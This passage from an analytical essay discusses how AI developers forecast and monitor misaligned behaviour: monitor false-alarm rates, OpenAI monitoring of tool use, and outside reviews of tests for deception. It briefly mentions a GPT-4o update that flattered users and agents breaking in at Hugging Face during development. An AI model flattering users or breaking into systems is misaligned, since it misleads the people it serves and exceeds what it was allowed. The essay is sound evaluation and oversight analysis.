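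Someone still has to notice rare failures when they occur. If one conversation in ten million contains a failure and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real failure, so over 99.9% of its alarms will be false. Developers therefore need further automatic checks before people can review the conversations that remain flagged.

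Monitoring also detects only what someone has decided to look for, which is why OpenAI missed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update in its small trial with real users.

OpenAI now monitors all tool use by the released GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. This combination makes sense because simulation is best at estimating fairly common problems before users encounter them, and monitoring can correct the estimates.

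Testing just before public release can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents' break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it. A developer could run a simulation before its own staff start using a model, as OpenAI did with Codex tasks, but would need to repeat it for each important version.

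### What would settle the question

The evidence for deployment simulation still comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which tested its own models on its own users' conversations with its own graders. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.4, and made forecasts for at least some of them before release. The most useful next step would take little work. OpenAI could publish those forecasts next to the rates it later measured, without improving the simulation in between, and include the "no change" forecast for comparison.

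One or two releases would not be enough to test this. If the simulation's predictions really are closer than a prediction of "no change" in 60% of categories, a study would need about 150 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing it at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 categories per release, that means seven or eight releases, and more if the categories tend to rise and fall together.

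At least one of those releases should add a major new ability, so that users' requests change. People should also check a random sample of replies from before and after release, including replies the grader did not flag, to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

Other companies could replicate the method on their own conversations without sharing them. They would need to register their forecasts before release and let an outside body compare them with the results. If the method worked for OpenAI but not for Anthropic or Google, some of its success would probably be due to ChatGPT's particular users or graders.

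Outsiders are starting to get some access to AI companies' models and internal tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought and will take no payment, but OpenAI decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

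This review covers OpenAI's tests but does not replicate its forecasts. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, which could include a replication. For that, Transluce would need to draw its own sample of conversations, use its own grader and register a forecast before OpenAI released the model.
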